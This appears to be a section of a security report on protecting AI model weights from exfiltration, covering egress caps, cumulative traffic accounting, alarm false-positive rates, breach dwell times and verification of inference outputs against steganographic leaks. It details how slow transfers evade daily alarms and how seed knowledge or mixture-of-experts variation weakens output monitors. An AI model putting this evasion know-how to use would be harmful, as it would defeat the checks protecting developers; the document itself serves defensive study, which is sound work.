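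Flow records don't show what the bytes contain, so data loss prevention (DLP) software tries to identify the content. *Data loss prevention as a privacy-enhancing technology* (Stallings, 2020) distinguishes data at rest on a disk, in motion across a network and in use on a computer, and DLP can examine all three.

In the simplest method, somebody labels a file as secret, and the software checks for the label whenever a person or program tries to send the file. This depends on employees labelling files correctly and on the label staying attached.

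Pattern rules look for content with a known form, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. According to Securosis' *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution*, they run quickly and are easy to set up, but they raise many false alarms and offer very little protection for unstructured intellectual property. A weight file usually has a header listing the model's layers, which a pattern could find, but the trillions of numbers after it have no form as distinctive as a card number.

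Fingerprinting software calculates a short code from each protected file, or from each part of it, and looks for the same codes in outgoing data. A company could cut its 4 TB weight file into 1 MB blocks and store a 32-byte code for each. The resulting 4 million codes would take up only 128 MB. The software would then recognise an unaltered block wherever it turned up, for instance when an engineer copies part of the model to the wrong server.

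Commercial DLP products mostly serve offices, and their limits reflect this. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* lists several cases the feature doesn't detect, including password-protected files and files larger than 4 MB. The smallest useful copy of the invented model is 125,000 times that size. A company that relies on DLP to protect its weights should ask the supplier about file-size limits and test the answer with a dummy file.

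All forms of content matching are weak once someone has transformed the data, because the new bytes no longer match the label, pattern or fingerprint that the software looks for. Flow monitoring still works because 500 GB of altered data still counts as 500 GB. However, ordinary traffic hides a 32-byte encryption key from flow monitoring, while DLP may recognise it. A company therefore needs DLP for accidental leaks and small secrets, and byte counts for the weights. It also needs to inspect the model's output separately for data hidden in answers to customers.

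### Daily alarms and running totals

Alarms on outward traffic usually go off when the rate passes a threshold, which works well against a fast theft. Suppose the invented company sets its alarm to go off whenever a machine sends more than 50 GB in a day beyond its normal traffic. A thief using a forgotten link of 1 gigabit per second would set it off in less than seven minutes, after sending a tenth of the 500 GB copy.

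An alarm set at 50 GB of outbound traffic per machine per day misses a transfer of 5 GB a day, which copies 500 GB of weights in 100 days. Lowering the threshold to 5 GB would catch the transfer, but ordinary traffic on any busy afternoon would also set off the alarm.

The alternative is cumulative accounting, which keeps a running total for each source and destination over weeks or months. The company subtracts the normal traffic and raises an alarm when the excess reaches a set fraction of the smallest useful copy. In the table, the threshold for both alarms is 50 GB, and the running total covers the last 90 days.

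| Extra data per day | Daily alarm | Sent after 30 days | Running total reaches 50 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | First day | 3 TB | First day |
| 20 GB | Never | 600 GB | Day 3 |
| 5 GB | Never | 150 GB | Day 10 |
| 1 GB | Never | 30 GB | Day 50 |

The length of the window and the alarm level together determine how slow a steady theft would have to be to go unreported:

shortest unreported theft = size of the copy × days in the window ÷ alarm level

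For the invented model this is 500 × 90 ÷ 50, or 900 days, by which time the model would be two and a half years old. With a 30-day window, it would be 300 days. The company should also keep such totals for each machine, each destination and the enclave as a whole, since one pair of addresses shows only part of the traffic.

Adding up traffic over many days also helps to separate a small, steady excess from random variation. Suppose the company can predict the enclave's daily traffic with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 5 GB. An extra 5 GB on one day is within the normal error. Over 30 days, an extra 5 GB a day adds up to 150 GB, while the random errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is only 5 × √30, or about 27 GB. The excess is then more than five times the typical error, far too much to be chance.

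The calculation assumes that each day's error is independent of the next, which is false when traffic is growing. If the invented site's traffic grew by 40 percent in three months, as Google's API traffic recently did, it would be sending 12 GB a day more by the end of the first month. A prediction based on last month's average would make the new customers' traffic look like theft. The company can instead count, outside the enclave, the answers that customers received that day and calculate how many bytes those answers should have taken.

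Running totals need very little storage. A site that stores a 100-byte daily total for each of 1,000 source-destination pairs would collect about 37 MB in a year. The company can keep those figures for years even if it deletes the detailed logs sooner.

Many organisations don't keep enough logs. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study of 661 incidents by the security company Sophos, found that missing logs were among the most common problems. Cases in which an organisation hadn't kept its logs long enough doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls store only seven days of logs by default, and a few only 24 hours. A company with such a firewall can't calculate a 30-day total of outbound traffic unless it copies the counts elsewhere. Mandiant considers even the usual 90 days of logs too short for long intrusions. It also reports that skilled intruders delete logs, and advises organisations to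 send logs to central storage immediately and to raise an alarm whenever a machine unexpectedly stops logging.

### How many alarms are false

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms, because thefts are rare. Suppose the invented company's monitoring examines 1,000 transfers a day, or 365,000 a year, and 10 of the year's transfers belong to a theft, a base rate of one in 36,500. Suppose also that the detector flags 90 percent of the thief's transfers and only 1 percent of the harmless ones.

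In a year it raises 9 true alarms and about 3,650 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 400 is a theft. At half an hour each, the ten alarms a day take an analyst five hours. After a few months, the analyst will probably close alarms faster than the evidence justifies, and may close a true one.

The company can combine signals, for example by also checking whether the sending machine showed unexplained storage use that week. Suppose this is true for 90 percent of the thief's transfers but only 1 percent of the harmless ones. Both tests together would then flag about 8 of the thief's transfers and 36 harmless ones. That is less than one alarm a week, and nearly one in five would be real.

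Those figures assume that harmless transfers set off the two detectors independently. That assumption will often be wrong, since a backup uses extra disk space and also sends a large file. Requiring both signals also raises the share of the thief's transfers that are missed from 10 percent to 19 percent. It seems better to use the combination to decide which alarms to open first than to discard those with only one signal.

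Combining signals is practical only if the logs are in one place and identify machines in the same way. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which draws on investigations of more than 750 major incidents, found that the evidence was often already in the logs, but defenders had to piece it together from several disconnected sources during the attack. Many of the organisations were running 50 or more security products.

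Detection is easier in a weight enclave because few programs run in it and few destinations are legitimate. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless transfer in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would raise about 36 false alarms a year, even without requiring a second signal. A company can measure its own rates instead of assuming them. AWS recommends regular simulated thefts. Trying to send out a dummy file of random numbers, as large as the smallest useful copy of the weights, would show how much gets out before somebody closes the connection.

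### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the period between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's M-Trends 2026, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean workers who had obtained IT jobs at the victims' companies. Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average.

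An intruder who sent 5 GB a day for 122 days would move 610 GB, more than the smallest useful copy of the invented model. This somewhat overstates the danger, because dwell time includes the days or weeks an intruder spends finding the data. An intruder who sent data at the full rate the cap allows, however, would finish sending the copy long before the median intrusion was detected.

Sophos reports a much shorter median of three days. Its cases come mainly from small organisations, 84 percent of them with fewer than 1,000 employees. Customers who already paid Sophos to monitor their networks discovered intruders after a median of two days, compared with five in its incident-response cases. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that constant monitoring shortens the delay.

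Attackers can steal data quickly. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), attackers in the fastest quarter of intrusions were stealing data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Sophos reports that theft occurs about 79 hours after an attack starts and only 1.87 hours before it is discovered.

An uncapped connection of 1 gigabit per second would carry about 840 GB in those 1.87 hours, enough for the entire copy. Under the invented site's egress limit, the thief would get about 16 GB, or 3 percent of the copy. A weight thief might have much longer, though. Many of the attacks in the study ended in ransomware, where attackers reveal themselves by locking the victim's files and demanding payment. Someone who wants to run a stolen model in private has no reason to reveal the theft.

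Mandiant found that organisations discovered the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of cases. An outside party told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in 14 percent. If a thief keeps stolen weights private, outsiders may never see anything to report, and the company would then have to rely on its own monitoring.

Sophos found that 79 percent of data thefts took place outside the victim's business hours. An alarm then helps only if somebody on duty has the authority to cut off a service with paying customers.

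All these figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true median is probably longer, especially for espionage, but the studies can't show by how much.

### How far company networks resemble a weight enclave

Most of these incidents took place on ordinary company networks, where employees browse the web, read e-mail and use outside software services. Palo Alto Networks found browser activity in nearly half of its cases, and in 23 percent the attackers exploited outside software services. An inference enclave has no employees browsing the web and permits only a few connections, so its outbound traffic is easier to judge than an office's.

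Monitoring is harder inside the enclave. A 4 TB transfer between two office computers would be extraordinary, but an inference site moves that much whenever a group of servers restarts. Research and training clusters have the drawbacks of both environments, with enormous internal transfers and many people running their own code.

The breach statistics are most relevant to the company's office network, where an intruder would probably start, for example by taking over an engineer's account. None of the studies covers the theft of a frontier model's weights, so a defender can't use them to estimate how long such a theft would go unnoticed. They do show that monitoring often fails for mundane reasons, such as logs deleted after a week.

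Thefts of several terabytes over a network have happened. Mandiant's 2013 report on APT1, a hacking group it linked to the Chinese military, described the theft of 6.5 TB of compressed data from a single organisation over ten months. That is 13 times the size of the invented model's smallest useful copy. Spread evenly, it comes to about 21 GB a day, less than half the 50 GB that would set off the daily alarm. A running total would have reached 50 GB on the third day. The real transfers were probably uneven, so a daily alarm might have caught some of them.

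Without enough monitoring, a theft from a closed network can go unnoticed and its size can stay unknown. In 2016 a CIA employee copied secret hacking tools from an internal development network, and the agency realised this only a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. The CIA's inquiry, which Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, found that the system didn't monitor users' activity and kept no adequate audit records. The investigators could say only that the employee had taken between 180 GB and 34 TB. For the invented company, 180 GB would be about a third of a useful copy, and 34 TB would be more than eight copies of the full 4 TB file.

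## Checking model outputs for hidden data

A company has to send the model's answers out of the weight enclave, because they are the service, but it can close, cap or monitor almost every other route out. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) note in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that a company can monitor the answers and limit their rate but can't close this channel completely.

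An intruder who controls the inference servers could smuggle out weights through steganography, which means hiding data inside ordinary-looking content, in this case the model's answers. An accomplice could receive the data simply by being a customer. The important quantity for the defender is the channel's capacity, or how many hidden bits each token could carry without being noticed.

### The gap that text filters leave

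A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 to 200,000, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits. Answers that used all this capacity would be gibberish, and a filter that measures how predictable the text is would catch them immediately.

Readable text has less room for hidden data, but still a lot, because a model could answer most prompts in many ways. The best lossless compression of chat text needs about 1.4 bits per token, which roughly measures how much the wording can vary. At that rate, the 500 billion tokens that the invented site sends out each day have room for about 88 GB of hidden data. A thief who could use all of that room would get the 500 GB copy out in six days.

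A better filter can't close this gap. Cryptographers proved in 2002 that, under standard assumptions, hidden messages can in principle use nearly all the unpredictability of ordinary text and still pass any practical check of the text alone.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, how to detect whether a provider is secretly running a cheaper version of a model. A check based on how predictable the text was worked until they adjusted the cheaper version to produce text that was, on average, as predictable as the original's. The check then did little better than chance.

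### Re-running a secret sample of answers

The company has something a text filter lacks, which is a trusted copy of the model. It can use this copy to work out what the server should have answered. A model's answers vary from one request to the next because the software makes random choices, but it generates those choices from a starting number called the seed. At each position the model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random amount generated from the seed. The token with the highest total goes into the answer:

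chosen token = the token *i* with the largest value of (scoreᵢ ÷ T + gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the random amount for token *i*, and T is the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. With the same prompt, seed and settings, the same model should choose the same tokens every time.

In November 2025, Rinberg and four co-authors proposed a checking scheme based on this fact:

1. A server between the enclave and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed, together with the versions of the model and software.
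2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of these records, which an intruder can neither predict nor influence.
3. The verification server runs the sampled records through the trusted copy and scores how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token.
4. The security team investigates the outliers. It can slow down or isolate the servers and customers involved.

The verification server reads the prompt and the finished answer together and gets the model's scores for every position in one pass, so it doesn't have to generate the answer again. Karvonen and colleagues say this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. It also keeps one mismatch from affecting the comparison of later tokens, because the model scores each token given the text that the customer actually received.

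Checking a small sample of answers is enough to expose a crude theft. If an intruder replaced whole answers with pieces of the weights, each 500-token answer would carry about 1 kilobyte, and the 500 GB copy would need 500 million answers. A company that checked one answer in 10,000 would, on average, reach the first false one after about 10 MB of the weights had left. It would then need to act quickly, because the site sends out about 42 GB an hour.

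To avoid this, the intruder has to keep every answer within the range that the verification server accepts as honest, so the width of that range determines how much data can leave.

### Why honest servers disagree

If honest servers always reproduced an answer exactly, the acceptable range would be a single answer, which could carry no hidden data. In practice their answers differ slightly, mainly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds the result, 1,008, to 1,010.

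Processors add up long lists of such numbers in an order that varies with the hardware, the software and the load. This causes the same tiny differences that can garble compressed answers, and they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can also change which experts process a token, which makes the differences larger.

Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when a second server checked them with the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates. Rinberg's team found similar behaviour when they sent OpenAI's commercial 4o-mini service one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of points, all the answers that were identical up to that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8 percent for a small open model on a server the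 team ran themselves.

### How the remaining choice limits hidden data

If the verification server would accept only one token at some position, the intruder has no choice there and can't convey anything. Two acceptable tokens allow at most one bit, and four allow two bits:

hidden bits at a position ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

Theorem 5.1 in the scheme's paper applies the same reasoning to a whole answer. The company sets a threshold of τ bits per token. An answer of ℓ tokens passes only if an honest server, given the seed, would have produced it with probability at least 2^(−ℓτ). Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, at most 2^(ℓτ) answers can pass.

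Now suppose a thief wants to send n random bits in one answer, without being flagged, to an accomplice who also knows the seed. If N answers can pass, the theorem gives this limit:

chance of success − 2^(−n) ≤ (N − 1) ÷ 2^n ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) ÷ 2^n

The term 2^(−n) is the chance that the accomplice guesses all the bits correctly. An answer that passes can reliably carry at most ℓτ hidden bits, and each additional bit roughly halves the chance of success. At 0.08 bits per token, a 500-token answer can reliably carry at most 40 bits. An attempt to send 60 would succeed about once in a million tries.

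The theorem holds for any hiding method, so the defender doesn't have to anticipate which one a thief will use. Rinberg's team thinks a skilled thief could get close to the limit. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, but for any threshold below about 17 bits per token that bound is above 100 percent and therefore useless, so the company has to measure the rate on honest traffic.

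The capacity would be lower if the accomplice didn't know the seed. Rinberg's team estimates that about 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens, which a further theorem translates into a limit of little more than 0.02 bits per token. The theorem assumes that seeds are long and secret, that the intruder can try only a limited number of alternatives, and that such positions occur independently of each other. Nobody has tested how many more such positions a thief could create by choosing the prompts.

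### Tests on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters

Rinberg's team tested the scheme on four open models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from real conversations, generated answers of up to 500 tokens, and counted how many different tokens the verification server would have accepted at each position.

About 0.1 percent of honest tokens from the 30-billion-parameter model got the worst possible score, so the team added a second test based on how highly the model had ranked the token before the random amounts were added. A token with a poor score is labelled "suspicious" if it ranked near the top and "dangerous" if it ranked lower. With a cut-off at about the eighth rank, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits instead of 17.

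For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic usable for hidden data, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. With prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, the scheme worked slightly less well. All these figures are upper limits calculated from honest answers, and no one tried to steal anything in the experiment. They also come from models far smaller than the invented model.

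The false-positive rate appears in the published accounts both as 0.01, which would be 1 percent, and as 0.01 percent. The second is presumably right, because the charts plot the rate in percent. A 500-token answer would contain an average of five false flags at a rate of 1 percent, but only one such answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01 percent.

The other is the unit in an example where a "1000Gb" model would take 1.25 days to leave under a cap of 800 GB a day. Gb normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 GB, which would leave in less than four hours. The 1.25-day figure is correct only if the model is 1,000 gigabytes.

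### A hundred days for the invented model

The hypothetical site sends out 1 TB of text a day, so a thief who can use 0.5 percent of it could take out 5 GB a day. At that rate, stealing the 500 GB copy would take 100 days, compared with half a day if the thief could use every byte. The full 4 TB file would take 800 days.

The 100-day estimate assumes the accomplice can read every answer the site sends. An accomplice who received only 1 percent of them, as a very large customer might, would need about 27 years. If the thief could also intercept other customers' answers outside the enclave, the time would be closer to 100 days.

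Compressing the text does not reduce the amount of hidden data it can carry. The 0.5 percent limit is a share of the uncompressed text, which is stored at 16 bits per token, so it allows 0.08 hidden bits per token. Lossless compression gives the customer exactly the same tokens, including anything hidden in their choice, so the site's 500 billion tokens a day can still carry 5 GB. Tenfold compression would cut the traffic to 100 GB a day, but applying the 0.5 percent to that figure would wrongly give 0.5 GB a day and a theft lasting 1,000 days.

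The compression ratios that Rinberg and colleagues report for their ten-question method also use a baseline of about 17 bits per token, so multiplying the two savings would count the same reduction twice. Sending fewer tokens would reduce the capacity for hidden data, so a site could gain time by shortening its answers, but not by only compressing them.

The two measures are still useful together, because the lower cap limits an intruder who sends raw data and verification limits one who hides it in the model's answers.

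### What the verification server has to be able to trust

The limit applies only to the choice of tokens, so the company has to deal separately with side channels, which are signals outside the text, such as variations in the timing of replies. It can reduce them by sending replies at a steady pace and in standard lengths. It should also let a message leave the enclave only if it answers a logged request.

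The logs have to match what customers received. If an intruder can send an answer without logging it, or log an innocent answer in its place, the verification server will find nothing wrong. The company should keep the log outside the inference servers and allow additions but no changes. It can store a short cryptographic code for each record on several independent machines, so that anyone who alters a record later would have to break into all of them to hide the change.

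The seeds need the same protection. An intruder who could choose them could send data out through that choice even if the model computed every token correctly. Rinberg's team therefore requires a trusted source of randomness and a limit on retries.

The verification server must be free of the intruder's control, although the intruder has already taken over similar machines. It is easier to protect than an inference server because it can be slow, needs little software and needs to send out little except its verdicts. A separate team could run it with software that predates the break-in. But it holds another copy of the weights, so it needs its own enclave and a very low egress cap.

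### What it costs

If 1 percent of a site's answers contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100. Rinberg's team estimates that one processor for verification could be enough for about 200,000 processors that serve customers. The estimate covers only drawing and re-running the sample. Recognising hidden data is harder when a thief stays close to the limit.

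Storage may cost more. If the invented site's customers send in 20 times as much text as they receive, a complete log grows by 21 TB a day. The log also contains private conversations, which the company would have to protect and eventually delete.

A company could instead make its servers fully reproducible, which would leave no room for hidden data in the choice of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that existing software can do this, but only while the hardware, the model and the serving software stay the same. Rinberg's team puts the extra computing time at about 60 percent. The company would still need the log and the verification server to detect a changed output.

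Many services also speed up their answers with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely token, which gives an intruder more tokens to choose from when hiding data. Rinberg's team explains how to adapt its checking scheme but did not test it on such a service.

### From suspicious tokens to an alarm

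The 2025 scheme scores individual tokens, and the company decides when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is to raise one at the first dangerous token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this rule on four open models, simulating 1,000 sequences of 250 honest answers for each model. The rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of each model's sequences. It also missed every simulated theft by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

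Raising an alarm at any mismatch would be no better, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead count answers with mismatches where the trusted copy clearly preferred another token, because rounding rarely causes such mismatches. They first measure how often such answers occur in honest traffic, then accumulate evidence over many answers, like a gambler who keeps betting that the server is dishonest.

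The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of mismatches in honest traffic is q, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor fixes before checking the answer. Suppose q is 10 percent and λ is 2. A mismatch then multiplies the stake by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 200, where the alarm goes off, is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another half a percent for errors in measuring q, we get at most a 1 percent chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

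The real monitor averages seven such bets, each with a different definition of a clear preference. It raised no false alarms in the simulations. When the intruder didn't know the seed, it caught every theft after a median of 6 to 14 answers, at hidden rates of 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. An intruder who knew the seed was much harder to catch:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch (%) | Highest hidden rate tested (bits per token) | Thefts caught within 250 answers (%) |
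|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | 0.036 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.047 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65 | 0.030 | 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75 | 0.046 | 1.7 |

The last two models are mixtures of experts, like most frontier-scale open models, and their honest answers vary more. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. Whatever the cause, the extra variation makes hidden data harder to detect. At 0.03 bits per token, the invented site's answers could carry about 1.9 GB a day, so stealing the 500 GB copy would take about 260 days.

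A real site could probably do better than these tests because it has far more honest answers to learn from. The experiment measured the honest rates from only 125 answers. Even if none of them had contained a certain kind of mismatch, the monitor would have had to allow for an honest rate of up to 5.6 percent. With 125,000 answers, that allowance would fall to about 0.006 percent, so the monitor could detect much smaller deviations. The site would have to repeat the measurement whenever its software, hardware or mix of customers changed, and make sure that no intruder was present at the time.

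Small secrets remain exposed. At 0.03 bits per token, a 32-byte encryption key needs only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 typical answers.

### Why a company might install it anyway

The same check also finds ordinary faults, which may help justify a new verification system even if weight theft alone is not urgent enough to do so. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how much higher the trusted copy scored its own token than the one the server sent, averaged over many tokens. It could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

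The method was weaker when the two servers used different hardware. When one type of NVIDIA processor served Qwen3-30B-A3B and another type checked its outputs, a small change in temperature was hard to distinguish from normal variation. Matching the hardware solved the problem, so a company should use the same hardware for its verification server as for its inference servers.

Karvonen and colleagues have released code that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, without changes to vLLM itself. The version of *DiFR* for the ICML machine-learning conference adds that a company can check any logged request afterwards, once both sides share the seed. After discovering a break-in, investigators could check months of past answers if the company had kept the prompts and seeds.

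Keri Warr, who co-authored all three studies, works at Anthropic, so at least one large developer knows the method well. Rinberg's team thanks a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings. But none of the studies includes results from a company's live traffic, and the 0.5 percent and 100-day figures depend on tests with small open models.

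## Estimating how long a theft would take and the chance of stopping it

Stealing the invented company's 500 GB copy would take at least 2.5 days if the intruder used all the bandwidth the cap allows, and about 100 days if they hid the data in the model's answers. The company's chance of stopping the theft in that time depends on how likely it is to notice the theft on any one day.

Suppose that on each day of the transfer the company has the same chance, p, of detecting it and cutting it off. The chance of missing it that day is 1 − p. If the days are independent, a theft that takes T days gets through with a probability of (1 − p)^T, so

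chance of stopping the theft = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Length of the theft | Chance of stopping it if p is 1% | Chance of stopping it if p is 5% | p needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| 5 days | 5% | 23% | 37% |
| 25 days | 22% | 72% | 9% |
| 100 days | 63% | 99% | 2.3% |

A company with a 1 percent chance of noticing each day would stop the 100-day theft more often than not, but would almost never stop the 2.5-day theft. With a 5 percent chance each day, it would stop the 2.5-day theft about one time in eight.

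Breach statistics give a rough idea of realistic values for p. The median time before discovery was 14 days in Mandiant's latest cases, which corresponds to a p of about 5 percent. The 122-day median for espionage corresponds to about 0.6 percent. Including undiscovered intrusions would lower both estimates.

### How compression changes the thief's odds

Brown and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how much compression helps a thief. In their scenario, the thief controls the servers of a public service and hides the weights in answers to accounts that the thief also controls. The time in days is

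T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

The inputs roughly describe GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 percent of about 100 million daily users. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the bits can carry hidden data. At that rate, the thief collects 0.6 GB a day and needs 6,000 days to get the full file. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days.

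They set p at 0.1 percent. The next table applies their formula to the four kinds of service they consider. The percentages are calculated from assumed inputs, and nobody has measured them.

| What each user receives per day | Time for the full file | Time after compression | Thief's success, full file | Thief's success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
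| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

If the company has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, it takes 1,000 days on average to notice. On the text service, compression greatly improves the thief's odds because it shortens the theft from about 6,000 days to less than 200. On the service with images, stealing even the uncompressed file takes 118 days, so the thief usually succeeds with or without compression.

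Compression can also matter for a service with images. If the company had a 5 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of success on that service from 0.2 to 83 percent, the same increase as for a text service with a 0.1 percent daily chance of detection. The result depends mainly on this daily chance, p, which Brown and colleagues call highly situational. They chose a low value because they expect attackers to adjust their activity to avoid notice.

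Brown and colleagues assume about five hidden bits per word, or 10 percent of the bits, which also looks too high for a company that checks its model's outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a checking scheme that would allow about 0.08 hidden bits per token, or 0.25 percent of the bits if a token takes up four bytes of ordinary text. At that rate, the compressed theft from the text service would take about 7,500 days, so checking would more than cancel the benefit of 32-fold compression. But the scheme covers only text, so the thief could still use images.

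### Why a constant daily chance is misleading

With a constant p, a thief always does best to finish as quickly as possible, because each day carries the same risk however much data leaves. Real monitoring is more likely to detect a large transfer than a small one, as Rinberg points out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. The model also leaves out the chance that the company notices the thief compressing data on its servers.

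Suppose the company has a 1 percent chance each day of noticing a transfer of 5 GB a day, and the thief doubles the rate to 10 GB, so that the theft takes 50 days instead of 100. If the daily chance stayed at 1 percent, the company's chance of stopping the theft would fall from 63 to 39 percent. If the daily chance doubled to 2 percent, the chance of stopping the theft would be 64 percent. If it rose to 4 percent, perhaps because the higher rate set off another alarm, the chance of stopping the theft would be 87 percent. A defender therefore has to estimate the daily chance at several transfer rates, since a single estimate could give the wrong answer about which thefts are most dangerous.

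The chances of detection on different days aren't independent either, because a monitoring system that can't detect a particular connection today probably won't detect it tomorrow. Suppose there is an even chance that the company's monitoring doesn't cover the thief's route at all, and otherwise it has a 2 percent chance of detecting the theft each day. The average daily chance is 1 percent, but the chance of stopping a 100-day theft is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if each day had an independent 1 percent chance. The chance of stopping the theft can't exceed 50 percent, however long it takes.

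Such a gap can come from how the company pools its evidence. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief might spread hidden data over all the answers to one customer, over the first token of answers to many customers, or over everything one processor produces. No single way of pooling suits every case, so a company that keeps totals only by customer could miss a theft that would show up in totals for each processor.

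Several independent monitoring systems are less likely than one to miss a theft. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable and counting the data on several distinct systems. Some could use hardware from a different manufacturing process, have no internet connection and show the total on a screen that staff watch. If two systems each had a 50% chance of missing the thief's route, and their faults were unrelated, both would miss it only 25% of the time. Two dashboards that read the same log would not reduce the risk in this way, because data missing from the log would be missing from both.

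The formula also assumes that the stolen weights are worth the same to the thief however long the theft takes. Suppose a model loses half its value to the thief every six months. It would be worth about two thirds of its original value after 100 days and about 3 percent after 900 days. Delay matters less to a thief who wants answers that the developer's safeguards block, because a model that can help with a dangerous task doesn't lose that ability when a better one appears.

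### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by how much time they leave for a response, and each type calls for a different main defence. A fast theft ends before people can intervene, an intermediate one takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes months or years.

The cap is the defence against fast thefts. No daily value of p helps if an intruder can copy the weights out in an hour, and the intruder may not care about being discovered once the copy is complete. At the invented site, the cap lengthens the theft from about an hour to days, which gives people time to respond.

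For an intermediate theft, the company relies mainly on cumulative accounting. In the earlier example, an extra 20 GB a day set off the running-total alarm on the third day, when the thief would have at most 12 percent of the copy. A constant p can't represent the company's chance of catching this theft, because that chance is low on the first two days and high on the third.

Cumulative accounting can miss a theft that takes 900 days or more. Separate daily checks could also catch it, for example by reviewing new connections or looking for unexplained copies of the weights. If each day's check had a 0.5 percent chance of finding the theft, and the checks had no permanent blind spot, they would find it 99 percent of the time over 900 days.

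Counting bytes can't detect weights hidden in answers, however fast or slowly they leave, so the company relies on re-running a random sample of answers. Rinberg and colleagues compare this to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can't tell when the guard is watching. Random checks can deter someone with a lot to lose, such as a customer whose identity the company has verified, but a foreign intelligence service using false accounts has much less to fear. The deterrent also fails if the thief can take everything in one action, so it depends on the cap to prevent that.

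### How quickly the company has to respond

The minimum transfer time sets a deadline for the company's response:

time to notice + time to confirm + time to cut the link < minimum transfer time

For the invented site, all three steps together must take less than 60 hours. Anthropic's stated aim for its limits amounts to the same requirement. The company reports that introducing bandwidth controls forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its detection and response.

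A 60-hour theft could finish over a weekend, before anyone looks at the alarm. If the alarm goes off at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief has 63 hours. At the full rate of 200 GB a day, the thief could send 525 GB in that time, which is more than the whole copy.

The company should aim to stop a theft in much less than 60 hours, because that deadline depends on uncertain assumptions. If the smallest useful copy is 250 GB rather than 500 GB, the deadline is 30 hours. Suppose the company takes 12 hours to notice the theft, four to confirm it and two to cut the link. In those 18 hours, the thief could take 150 GB, which is 30 percent of a 500 GB copy or 60 percent of a 250 GB copy. To hold the loss to 50 GB, the company has to finish all three steps within six hours.

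If a thief filled the link, the company would notice a problem within minutes. But confirming a theft could take longer, because engineers would probably suspect a fault or a surge in demand first. If they responded by raising the cap, they would speed up the theft. The on-duty team should therefore compare the bytes leaving the enclave with the answers customers are receiving before anyone changes the cap.

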